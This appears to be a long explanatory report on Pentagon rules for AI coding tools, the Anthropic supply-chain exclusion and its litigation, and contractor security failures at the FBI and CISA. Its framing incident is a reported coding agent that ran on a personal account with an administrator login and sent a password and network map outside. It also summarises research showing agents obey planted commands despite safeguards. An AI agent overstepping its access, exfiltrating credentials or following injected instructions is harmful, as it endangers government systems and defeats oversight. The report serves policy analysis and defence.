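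The case concerns statements to auditors, not a late incident report, and no source connects this platform with the system in WIRED's article. It still bears on Triner's argument, because Accenture has reported a serious problem of its own before and has seen how much trouble can follow. Accenture has said in its financial filings that its federal business voluntarily disclosed the matter to the government, and that it then faced a civil investigation under the False Claims Act.

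## The Pentagon's September 2026 rules on AI coding tools and the tools it approves

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), issued in September 2026, restricts which AI tools people may use to write Pentagon software. Its rules would have forbidden the setup WIRED described, but they almost certainly took effect after the Accenture worker had connected the agent.

The document is DoW Instruction 8430.01. "DoW" stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Defense Department. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the instruction on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. Most of its 37 pages are about delivering software faster and reusing code the department already has. The part on AI is less than three pages long and broadly favors the technology, describing AI-assisted development as a "significant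 force multiplier".

### Which AI services may handle government code

The central rule bans entering non-public information into a generative AI service, or having the service process it, unless the service runs on the department's own information systems and the department has approved it for its personnel. The rule covers code, configuration scripts, schematics, documentation and "infrastructure definitions", which are files that describe servers and networks so that software can set them up automatically.

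A personal Claude Code account fails the first condition because the model runs on outside servers. No retelling of WIRED's article mentions an approval that would meet the second. The words "processed by" matter because a coding agent opens files on its own. The worker could have broken the rule as soon as the agent read its first non-public file, even without pasting anything in.

The instruction never mentions login credentials, but its list of protected material only gives examples, and a password to a Pentagon system is plainly non-public. A map of NIPRNet would count as a schematic. But the ban applies only to generative AI services. If the outside website in WIRED's account had no AI model behind it, sending the map there could only have violated other rules, such as those on controlled unclassified information (CUI).

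When the department's organizations use AI services to develop its proprietary software, the vendor must also guarantee by contract that it will not train public or outside models on government data or users' prompts, and designated officials must be able to audit and monitor the use. A personal Claude account meets neither condition, because Anthropic's consumer terms allow training unless the user opts out and officials cannot audit accounts they are unaware of.

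The instruction also cites older guidance against unapproved "click-through" license agreements, which a user accepts by ticking a box, as people typically do with the terms of a personal AI plan. Organizations in the department can request an exception to any of these rules through an internal portal, but it would be strange to request one for someone's private account.

### Code written by AI

The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", so nobody may assume it is sound because a capable model wrote it. The code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. The review must cover security weaknesses, logical errors and subtle bugs, among other things, before the code joins a project. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

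These rules would not have stopped the worker from connecting an agent. They might have caught bad code afterwards, and their explicit mention of logical errors partly addresses Jake Williams's complaint that automated scans miss them. But the human approval requirement only works if reviewers know that an AI wrote the code. WIRED's sources said the agent saved its work under the worker's identity. A reviewer would have seen an ordinary change from a colleague with a valid login and had no reason to apply the stricter rule.

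The rule on records has the same weakness. Software projects must list the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code, much as they already list the outside components in a program. Investigators could then tell fairly quickly which parts of a system a faulty model had helped generate or test. But the list would reveal a personal account only if the worker recorded it, and a worker hiding the account would leave it off.

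Under the instruction, developers and their teams "remain fully accountable" for the security and integrity of code they generate with AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to suggest that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. A programmer could not excuse a dangerous flaw by blaming the model. But the sentence is about code, and the most serious allegation in WIRED's report is that the agent sent out a password and a map while it was working. The instruction also sets no penalties, so any punishment would have to come from the contract, the worker's access agreement or the law.

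### Finding a hidden agent

The instruction's part on software licenses contains the provision most likely to expose an unapproved AI tool. The department's organizations must keep an automated inventory of their commercial software and subscriptions and connect it to their security monitoring, to find and deal with unauthorized software and "shadow IT". Shadow IT is technology, such as a personal coding agent, that people use at work without the knowledge of the staff responsible for it.

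Whether this would work depends on where the program is installed. An inventory of government computers could reveal Claude Code on one of them. If the worker ran it on another machine and it logged in remotely, the inventory would show nothing unusual. Defenders would then have to notice the agent's behavior, such as commands arriving faster than a person could type them, or data being sent to an unfamiliar website.

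The instruction also requires organizations to monitor and protect the automated systems that test and release their code, treating them as critical infrastructure. That could help too, since the agent was reportedly writing and deploying code. But the instruction sets no deadline for finding an unapproved tool, so an agent could run for two months, as this one reportedly did, without anyone missing one.

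### Contractors and borrowed logins

The instruction applies to the department's own organizations, including the military services, the defense agencies and the combatant commands. It does not list contractors, but some of its language is broad enough to cover their work. Its definition of covered software includes programs that others develop or operate "on behalf of" the department, and its accountability rule refers to developers without specifying their employer.

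An internal Pentagon instruction does not normally bind a company unless the government puts the requirement into the contract or the conditions for using its systems. An official who knowingly let Accenture staff use a personal account would have violated the instruction, but Accenture's obligations would depend on documents that are not public. Separate clauses and certifications do bind contractors.

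The instruction does not change the Director of National Intelligence's authority over protecting intelligence agencies' information systems. The system WIRED described served several intelligence agencies, so intelligence community rules may have governed it, either alone or alongside the Pentagon's.

The instruction does not mention AI agents at all, which is its most surprising gap. Its rules fit a programmer who gives an AI service some material and gets code back. They don't address whether an agent may log in as a person, whether it needs its own account, or which commands it may run without asking. The instruction requires "least privilege" for accounts as a design feature of the software the department builds, not as a limit on the tools used to build it.

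No rule therefore specifically covers the central detail in WIRED's report, an agent with an administrator's login. The ban on unapproved tools would cover what the agent read, and general rules against sharing passwords would probably cover giving it the login. Neither would stop a worker from giving such a login to an approved agent on the Pentagon's own servers, unless the approval or the system's terms of use forbade it.

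### Why the rules probably came too late

The worker almost certainly made the connection before the rules applied, perhaps many months before. WIRED published its article 51 days after the instruction took effect, so an agent connected on 8 September that ran for two full months would still have been running on publication day. But WIRED's sources described the run as over, and Accenture said that someone had already investigated. At most, the last few weeks of the run could have overlapped with the rules.

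Davies signed the instruction about two months before the article appeared, so the instruction cannot be a response to the article. Even if officials knew about the incident itself by the summer, it was probably not their main reason for writing the rules. The instruction doesn't mention any incident, only a small part of it concerns AI, and documents of this length usually pass between offices for months before anyone signs them. Harper linked the ban to a general worry about leaks through commercial AI tools.

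The worker's choice of tools was already restricted before September, because the ban on unapproved AI services relies on two older instructions, one on cybersecurity and one from December 2019 on outside systems that process the department's non-public information. A security officer who found the agent in February would probably have had ample grounds to shut it down. The September text added an explicit statement about AI, which leaves programmers less room to claim that the general rules were unclear.

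### GenAI.mil, the approved alternative

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Elon Musk's xAI model, Grok, on 31 August 2026, the day Davies signed the instruction. The Pentagon had also planned to include Claude until its dispute with Anthropic, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

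All three models have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for cloud systems that handle sensitive unclassified data. Programmers can therefore show these models material that is off limits to a personal account. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's approval came after months of security testing.

The portal was designed for more than 3 million people, including contractors. It had attracted over 1.7 million users by September, according to *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus. That total includes people who used the portal only once.

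If the incident took place in 2026, as WIRED's sources said, an approved chatbot was already available on the Pentagon's unclassified network. The worker may not have had access to it, and it may not have done what they wanted. Vincent described the new ChatGPT service as built around chat, files, projects and customized assistants, with more features to follow, and meant mainly for document-heavy work such as planning and logistics. The worker reportedly connected Claude Code to avoid copying each piece of code into place and starting each server by hand, which anyone using a chat window to write software has to do.

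An approved coding agent would be a closer substitute for Claude Code. The Pentagon began rolling out Google's agents for unclassified work in March, but agents that handle office tasks can't necessarily deploy software. The September instruction names no approved products and refers readers to a department cybersecurity website for the approval process, so it does not by itself show whether the worker could have obtained a coding agent legitimately.

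### The Army's own agents

While the Pentagon was restricting unapproved AI tools, the Army was giving AI agents more work on its networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), a DefenseScoop article, describes Task Force Lexington, a team that Army Cyber Command set up in April. The task force began with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineering. Cyber protection teams, which defend networks, are normally made up of people, but by 12 October the task force had planned one made up entirely of agents.

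Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the task force introduces the agents gradually. It trains them and lets them operate in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them, and over time the agents move into the Army's part of the Pentagon network. Each agent has a narrow role, and the command loosens the limits as it gains confidence.

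This is nearly the opposite of the setup in WIRED's report, in which an agent reportedly started with an administrator's powers on a working network and nobody in charge seems to have known about it. Eubank said that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point", but he runs the program, so his assessment is not independent. The limits have also not yet been tested on the wider range of jobs he plans.

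The Army is also buying agents from industry. More than 100 companies responded to Project Griffin, its plan for a group of agents to defend its networks, and officials had narrowed the list to two by mid-October. Eubank spoke 17 days before WIRED published its article, so the Army's plans were already well advanced.

### New training requirements in November

On 17 November, nearly three weeks after the article, Pentagon official Mark Gorak announced that AI would become a mandatory part of training for all of the department's cybersecurity roles (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). Vincent's article does not mention the Accenture worker or WIRED's report. It presents the change as a response to adversaries who use AI to find software flaws and deceive people.

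The change continues a policy in the September instruction, which already required suitable members of software teams to learn its AI rules, common weaknesses in AI-generated code and how to prompt a model to write safer code. That should make it harder for a programmer to claim not to know about the ban on unapproved tools. In Vincent's report, Gorak did not describe the content of the new training, so it is unclear whether it covers what can happen when a person gives an agent their password.

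Gorak also said the department was short of about 24,000 cybersecurity workers, in a workforce of around 240,000. This shortage could matter more than the training, because people have to review the alerts that a hidden agent sets off.

### The dispute over agents in sensitive settings

People often use personal AI tools because their employer offers nothing as good. If the employer only bans these tools, some workers will keep using them in secret, where the employer can't monitor them. An approved tool gives workers less reason to hide what they use and keeps the data and logs where security staff can reach them. The Pentagon's instruction applies similar reasoning to software security in general, and aims to use approved platforms to "make the secure path the easy path".

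The argument that approved tools reduce the temptation to use personal accounts is plausible, especially for contractors whose clients want faster and cheaper work. It is hard to test because neither the department's user count nor its announcements show how many people stopped using personal accounts after GenAI.mil opened. The worker reportedly chose a personal agent when the Pentagon already had an approved chatbot, which could mean that approved tools don't reduce the temptation, or that this one was too limited to do so.

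The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, advises organizations not to use AI agents in national security, cyber defense or critical infrastructure, regardless of who approves them. This is mainly because agents can follow commands planted in what they read, a flaw the institute considers inherent in the design of current models. It tested agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI and found that their existing safeguards did not prevent them from following such commands.

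AI Now's warning is broad, but it is most specific about agents that read untrusted material and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. The agent in WIRED's account had internet access and an administrator's login, so it closely fits that description, as would an approved agent with the same access. Approval can determine where the model runs and whether the vendor may train on the data, but it does not stop the model from following a planted command. An agent on the Pentagon's own servers could still send a map of the network to an outsider if the network allowed the outbound traffic.

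The institute also doubts that human oversight solves the problem. People who must approve an agent's actions all day grow tired and start approving them without checking, and they tend to trust a machine that is usually right. These problems are less serious in the reviews in the September instruction, because a reviewer has time to examine a change and reject it before it joins the project. Even so, a reviewer with several times as much code to read will be tempted to skim.

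Army officials answer that adversaries already use AI against the United States and that the technology is too powerful not to use. That argument supports some uses of agents, but not every use. AI Now accepts that organizations may reduce the risk by limiting an agent's autonomy, but expects them to have trouble eliminating it. The two sides disagree less about a case like the one WIRED reported than their general positions suggest, because the Army's own limits would rule out an unsupervised agent with administrator privileges.

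Michael Aaron Cody, who wrote the FPIF commentary, objects to approved tools for a different reason. He thinks routine use will make people less cautious. As millions of users upload files and save projects, the portal accumulates information that would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and users may become careless about what they type into any AI system. He does not think training can solve this.

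Cody's point about accumulation is stronger because it resembles Williams's worry that harmless pieces of CUI can add up to something secret. His point about habits is more speculative. He cites research in which people told conversational programs more than they told other humans, but he has no data on how GenAI.mil's users behave. Material they enter there also stays on a system built to hold it, so it poses a much smaller problem than the same material in a personal account.

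### Few people to oversee responsible use

Approved tools also need people to set standards for them and check how they perform. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon does this work. It found staffing and coordination problems in the department's program for "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy.

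*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office that runs the program had filled just three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the department had authorized the positions in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, and that GAO thought the office unlikely to fill the vacancies during its reorganization. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete.

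The council that coordinates the program did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance materials for generative AI. The council still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

More staff at the Responsible AI office would not necessarily have prevented the reported incident. The office sets policy and supports testing across the department, while network defenders are responsible for finding unauthorized programs on NIPRNet. The shortage matters more for official agents, because the September instruction requires organizations to set performance standards for each AI capability before using it and to monitor the results continuously. The office is one place they would turn to for help.

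GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects out of 378 are too few to represent the whole department, and GAO does not generalize from them.

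## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and what it means for contractors

The Pentagon spent most of 2026 trying to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, for reasons unrelated to Accenture or leaked passwords. In March it designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products on security grounds. The designation restricts the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts but leaves contractors free to use it for other work. It is not publicly known whether the Accenture worker's agent ran before or after the designation.

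### How the dispute began

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and believed that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

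On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation on social media, adding that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

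Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. On 5 or 6 March (the courts give different dates), the department's chief information officer ordered its organizations to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems and networks within 180 days, or by early September. The order also applied to defense companies' current and future contracts.

### The legal basis

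Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or weapons, and guards against the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. Its definition of a supply-chain risk covers "any person" and includes extracting data from a product or otherwise manipulating it. A California court threw out the Section 3252 designation in August, so the exclusion now rests on the 2018 act.

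The government applies that act to contractors through standard contract clauses. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) explains that these clauses restrict the use of a designated product in performing the contract. Contractors generally have to watch for such use, make reasonable inquiries about it, report it within three business days of identifying it, and plan how to reduce the risk.

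Whether these duties apply to any particular contract is less certain. The clauses enforce orders issued under the act, and the Washington law firm Wiley noted in April, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), that the government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic. In July Mayer Brown wrote only that the designation "may trigger" the duties. It added that some contractors were receiving demands under contracts that lacked the relevant clause. The Pentagon can also write the exclusion into a contract directly, as its March order told officials to do.

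### Which uses of Claude the designation covers

The designation restricts the use of Claude to perform a Pentagon contract. It clearly covers a product with Claude built into it, or a subcontractor that uses Claude to deliver its share of the work. It is less clear whether it covers a programmer who uses Claude only as a tool. According to Wiley, the Justice Department said in the California lawsuit that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a Pentagon national security system.

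This assurance sounds close to what the Accenture worker was reportedly doing, but it would probably not have helped. It did not cover the 2018 act, and the government's lawyers added that the Pentagon could forbid such use by other means. The agent also reportedly did more than write software: it logged in to a Pentagon system and started servers. That is much closer to the danger the appeals court accepted in September, the integration of Claude "into the Department's information systems, by the Department or its contractors", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

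This designation applies only to Pentagon contracts, so contractors may still use Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies. Hegseth announced a ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic in a February post, but the government conceded in the California case that no statute supported it. Accenture has a large stake in this distinction because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 that included training about 30,000 of its staff on Claude.

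Systems that support both kinds of work are harder to classify. Mayer Brown advises contractors to list separately any use of Claude in business systems that indirectly support federal contracts. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. The law doesn't require that, but a company that doesn't use Claude has less to explain.

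### An employee's personal account

Neither Mayer Brown nor Wiley discusses employees' personal accounts, but by their reading the designation applies when someone uses Claude to perform the contract, so it should not matter who paid for the subscription. It does not cover a contractor's employee who plans a vacation with Claude at home. The Accenture worker was reportedly writing and deploying code on a Pentagon system, which was presumably contract work. If the agent ran after 3 March and the contract carried the exclusion, the rules would probably have applied even though the account was personal.

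Accenture could argue that it had no way of knowing about the worker's personal Claude account. The "reasonable inquiry" in the standard clause covers information a company already has and doesn't require an audit, and a private subscription might leave no trace in an employer's records. Accenture could also argue that the worker acted without permission, so the company itself was not using Claude. That argument is weaker because the worker was apparently trying to get the company's work done faster.

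Once the company found out, however, it might have had to file a report within three business days. This duty is separate from the 72-hour rule and applies even without a leak, because it covers the mere use of the excluded product. Accenture might therefore have had to report the agent even if its investigators were right that no credentials left the network.

By July 2026, agencies and prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, were also asking firms to certify that they did not use Claude. Mayer Brown found the requests inconsistent. One form was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Some prime contractors wanted subcontractors to certify that they had done a comprehensive audit, and many questionnaires cited the federal law against false statements.

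An unapproved personal account makes such a certificate risky. If a company certifies in July that nobody uses Claude on its contract while one employee secretly does, the certificate is false. The false-statements law punishes only people who lie knowingly and willfully, so an honest signer has a good defense, but a signer who already knew about the agent would not. No public record shows whether Accenture signed a certificate for the contract in WIRED's report.

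### The rulings in California and Washington

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It challenged the Section 3252 designation in a trial court in California, where Judge Rita Lin suspended it on 26 March.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public, and that Section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a Claude model once the model is running on Pentagon systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings are hard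 to inspect. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The Washington court was more favorable to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier can pose a risk under the act without any bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department would eventually need those versions because it could not use AI systems that are never updated.

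Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the act targets deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct and that the majority's reading would let the Pentagon threaten any supplier that openly insists on limits. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court. Its analysis, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warns that the decision creates uncertainty for commercial companies that want to work with the military.

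The two rulings can both stand because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found that the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

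On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Searches up to early December found no decision on the request, so the designation apparently remains in force.

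Those searches also found no court filing or official statement that mentions WIRED's report. Anthropic requested a rehearing 16 days before the article came out. The filings listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse stop in August, so a later filing could mention the report.

If officials knew about the agent during the lawsuits, they had some reason to mention it, since they were arguing that Claude endangered Pentagon systems. They may not have known, or may have thought it irrelevant or too sensitive for a public court. The Pentagon told the California court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for software intrusions, but it did not claim to have found any wrongdoing. An audit of officially installed products could easily miss a personal account.

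### Does the report vindicate the exclusion?

Supporters of the exclusion could point out that, according to WIRED, Claude ran on a Pentagon network and sensitive data appears to have left it. A personal account also gives Anthropic more control than the official versions of Claude did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a monitoring system that could not intervene and whose results Anthropic could not see. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. A Pentagon project that came to depend on a worker's personal account would therefore risk the kind of interruption the department feared.

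WIRED's sources described a worker who gave an agent an administrator's login and internet access. They did not describe an interruption, a refusal or a change to the model. The government's argument in court concerned Anthropic's influence over Claude. The government cited the company's refusal to allow all lawful uses, its ability to change the model, and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. None of these would explain why a password ended up on an outside website.

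Another company's coding agent with the same access could have caused the same problem, since OpenAI's agents also followed planted commands in the AI Now Institute's tests. Some models probably resist such commands better than others, so the choice of supplier may matter somewhat. But WIRED's report does not vindicate the exclusion, because it does not compare the danger Claude posed with that of the alternatives.

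### Does it show that excluding a vendor fails?

Critics of the exclusion could draw the opposite lesson, that workers will use a tool they like whatever the Pentagon does about the company that makes it. Whether the incident supports that lesson depends on when in 2026 the agent ran.

| When the agent ran | State of the exclusion |
|---|---|
| January and February | No designation yet, and the Pentagon was using Claude officially |
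| March to June | Designation in force, with 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| July onward | Agencies and prime contractors asking companies to certify that they did not use Claude |

If the agent ran in January and February, that would reveal nothing about the exclusion, which didn't exist yet. A run in the spring would be weak evidence against it, since the Pentagon was still removing the products it had bought itself. The critics' argument would be much stronger if the agent ran in July or later, when contractors were being told to find and remove Claude.

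Even then, a single worker's case would show only that the exclusion is imperfect. Judging whether it works would require figures on how many contractor employees used Claude on Pentagon work before and after March, and nobody has published them. The Pentagon's own example was also mixed, since Defense One (2026) reported in May that the department was still using Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software flaws. Emil Michael, the official whose memo had justified the designation, called Mythos "a different product in some ways".

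An exclusion can also lead to technical measures that do affect personal accounts. In March, for example, Department of Homeland Security leaders ordered firewall blocks to keep staff from reaching Anthropic's tools. A similar block on NIPRNet could have cut off the Accenture worker's agent, but only if the agent was running on a Pentagon computer. The retellings of WIRED's article do not mention whether the Pentagon had such a block.

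The designation probably made little difference to whether the worker was allowed to connect the agent. In June 2025 the government authorized Claude for cloud systems that handle controlled unclassified information, but that authorization did not extend to an individual's consumer plan. The worker would have needed permission both before and after March, and would still need it if Anthropic won its case.

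## Two other contractor security failures of 2026 and what followed

Nobody has publicly faced a penalty over WIRED's report, but two other contractor security failures in 2026 had known consequences. The FBI blamed a breach of its employees' personal data on a contractor who had missed a security update. CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian government networks, learned that a contractor had been keeping the agency's passwords on a public website. Each agency cut off the individual contractor's access. There is no public sign that either person's employer lost a contract.

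### The FBI breach

The hacking group ShinyHunters claimed that it broke into the FBI on Monday, 21 September 2026, and took data on staff and job applicants, according to CBS News' *Cybercriminal group claims it stole FBI personnel and applicant data* (2026). The next day it gave the news site 404 Media a sample file. Raw Story's *FBI blindsided as hackers claim to steal data on 'all employees'* (2026) reports that the group claimed to hold records on all FBI employees and everyone who had applied to join, including addresses, phone numbers and information about spouses. Sabin's *FBI investigating claims that a major cybercrime group stole sensitive personnel data* (2026) reports that the FBI was investigating the claim by that evening.

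DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*, wrote that the stolen data exposed analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. On 28 September the group said it would not publish the material and called the incident a "marketing campaign", according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *ShinyHunters says it won’t publish FBI data*. The promise gives the employees little assurance, because they cannot check whether the group has sold or shared copies. Two days after the announcement, the FBI was vowing to go after the hackers, McLaughlin (2026) reported in *FBI hunting the hackers who stole its employees' sensitive data*.

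The FBI removed a contractor on 5 October, two weeks after the claimed break-in. *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026), published that day, includes a statement to Reuters from Brett Leatherman, the bureau's cyber chief. He attributed the removal to a security failure on a platform managed by an outside organization, where a contractor had failed to install "a security patch explicitly issued to secure the platform". A patch fixes a known software flaw, so by Leatherman's account the breach was preventable.

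Leatherman named neither the organization nor the software. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that they were Accenture and PeopleSoft, an Oracle product for managing personnel. ShinyHunters had also said that it got in through PeopleSoft, which gives that detail some support. Only the two sources identified Accenture, although the company did not deny it. Accenture told Reuters that it was "proud to support the mission of the FBI" and would go on supporting it, but did not answer questions about the contractor or the patch.

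In government, "contractor" can mean a company or one of its workers. Leatherman distinguished the organization that managed the platform from the contractor who missed the patch. Reuters took the contractor to be a person but could not establish that person's name or current employment status. So the FBI traced the failure to a company's platform but announced a consequence only for an individual. Accenture's reply suggests that it kept its FBI work, and no later report contradicts this, but the bureau has not publicly discussed the contract.

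It is also unclear how much blame the individual deserved. *Accenture contractor removed over blunder in lead up to FBI breach* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that David Neeson of the security company Barrier Networks suggested there might have been a good reason to hold back the patch, such as a possible effect on another critical system. Updates sometimes break the software around them, so careful administrators test them first. If an important update depended on one person remembering it, that person's managers had failed too. Outsiders could examine the stolen data, but they have not seen the maintenance records that would show who knew about the patch and for how long.

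The damage may extend beyond the FBI. Francey Hakes, head of the Justice Department's Executive Office for U.S. Attorneys, warned in a memo that the hackers had probably reached the data of employees across the department, according to Raw Story's *Kash Patel dealt humiliating blow as ‘major’ hack threatens to spread* (2026). The only publicly known penalty is still the removal of one contractor.

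### How CISA's passwords became public

The second failure was closer to what WIRED described, because it involved a contractor with administrative rights and a personal account. On 13 November 2025, an employee of Nightwing, a contractor based in Virginia, created an online code repository on GitHub called "Private-CISA", which anyone could open despite its name. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, the employee had switched off a GitHub setting that blocks users from publishing credentials.

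One file in the repository held administrative credentials for three servers on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government. Another listed plain-text usernames and passwords for dozens of internal CISA systems. Many of the passwords were a platform's name followed by the current year. Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at GitGuardian, which scans public code for exposed credentials, said he had believed "it was all fake" until he looked more closely.

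Philippe Caturegli, founder of the security consultancy Seralys, tested the cloud keys and found that they gave access to three GovCloud accounts with extensive rights. The repository also contained passwords for the store of software packages that CISA uses to build its programs. Caturegli warned that an intruder could hide a backdoor in one of those packages, which CISA would then install every time it built new software. Jake Williams had the same worry about code on NIPRNet, but in CISA's case outsiders had seen the credentials and confirmed that some worked.

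GitGuardian's scanner found the repository on 13 May 2026, according to Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach*. GitGuardian sent nine automated alerts and got no reply. *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* (Krebs, 2026) reports Valadon's view that CISA ignored them. However, GitGuardian's system sends alerts to the account that published the credentials, so some or all of the emails may have reached only the contractor. Valadon also tried a CISA portal meant for reporting flaws in other organizations' products. On 15 May he contacted Krebs, who alerted the agency.

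The repository soon went offline, but the cloud keys kept working for about 48 more hours. On 20 May Dylan Ayrey, who created a tool for finding leaked credentials, told Krebs that a different key still gave full access to all the code in one of CISA's GitHub organizations. CISA apparently canceled that key after Krebs passed on the warning. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that CISA was still replacing other keys more than a week after the first alert.

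### What CISA disclosed

CISA confirmed the exposure when Krebs first reported it on 18 May. In a detailed account published on 9 July, CISA said the contractor had copied its code to a personal GitHub account "for the purpose of creating cloud infrastructure autonomously". The Accenture worker reportedly had a similar aim, to automate writing code and starting cloud servers. Nothing public indicates that the Nightwing employee used an AI agent. Caturegli had suspected a simpler purpose, copying files between a work laptop and a home computer, and the employee may have had both.

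The agency revoked the individual's access and took its development environment offline. It then replaced every credential in the environments where that person had been an administrator, including those that had not leaked. A similar cleanup would make sense for the system in WIRED's report, since an administrator's login can expose other people's credentials.

CISA concluded from its logs that the leak had exposed no customer or mission data and that the leaked credentials "were not used outside of CISA's environments". The second statement is ambiguous because Caturegli had used some of the keys to test them. CISA may have meant that the credentials opened no systems beyond its own, or that it found no malicious use. Ayrey thought criminals or foreign governments had probably noticed the files, because attackers also watch GitHub's public feed of changes. Attackers could have seen a key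 without using it, so Ayrey and CISA may both be right, but outsiders cannot check the logs.

Experts also disagreed about whether technology could have prevented the leak. Adam Boileau, who co-hosts the security podcast *Risky Business*, argued that no technical control can stop a worker from opening a personal account and putting an employer's files there. CISA nevertheless limited its users' uploads to public repositories, using software that monitors individual computers. That should block the most direct route from an agency computer, but it would do little about files already on a worker's home computer, where Boileau's argument is stronger. An agency trying to block personal AI accounts would face the same problem.

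Valadon praised CISA for publishing both its successes and its mistakes. The mistakes included unclear channels for reporting a leak and having no response plan for incidents involving GitHub, so staff had to write one during the emergency. CISA did not name Nightwing in its account or mention any penalty for the company.

Nightwing declined to comment in May and referred questions to CISA. A year earlier it had joined Raytheon in settling the False Claims Act allegations about a business it had bought from Raytheon. Those allegations concerned a different system, but after that settlement Nightwing might expect closer scrutiny of a second security failure. CISA has not announced the result of any review of Nightwing's contract.

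### The letters from Congress

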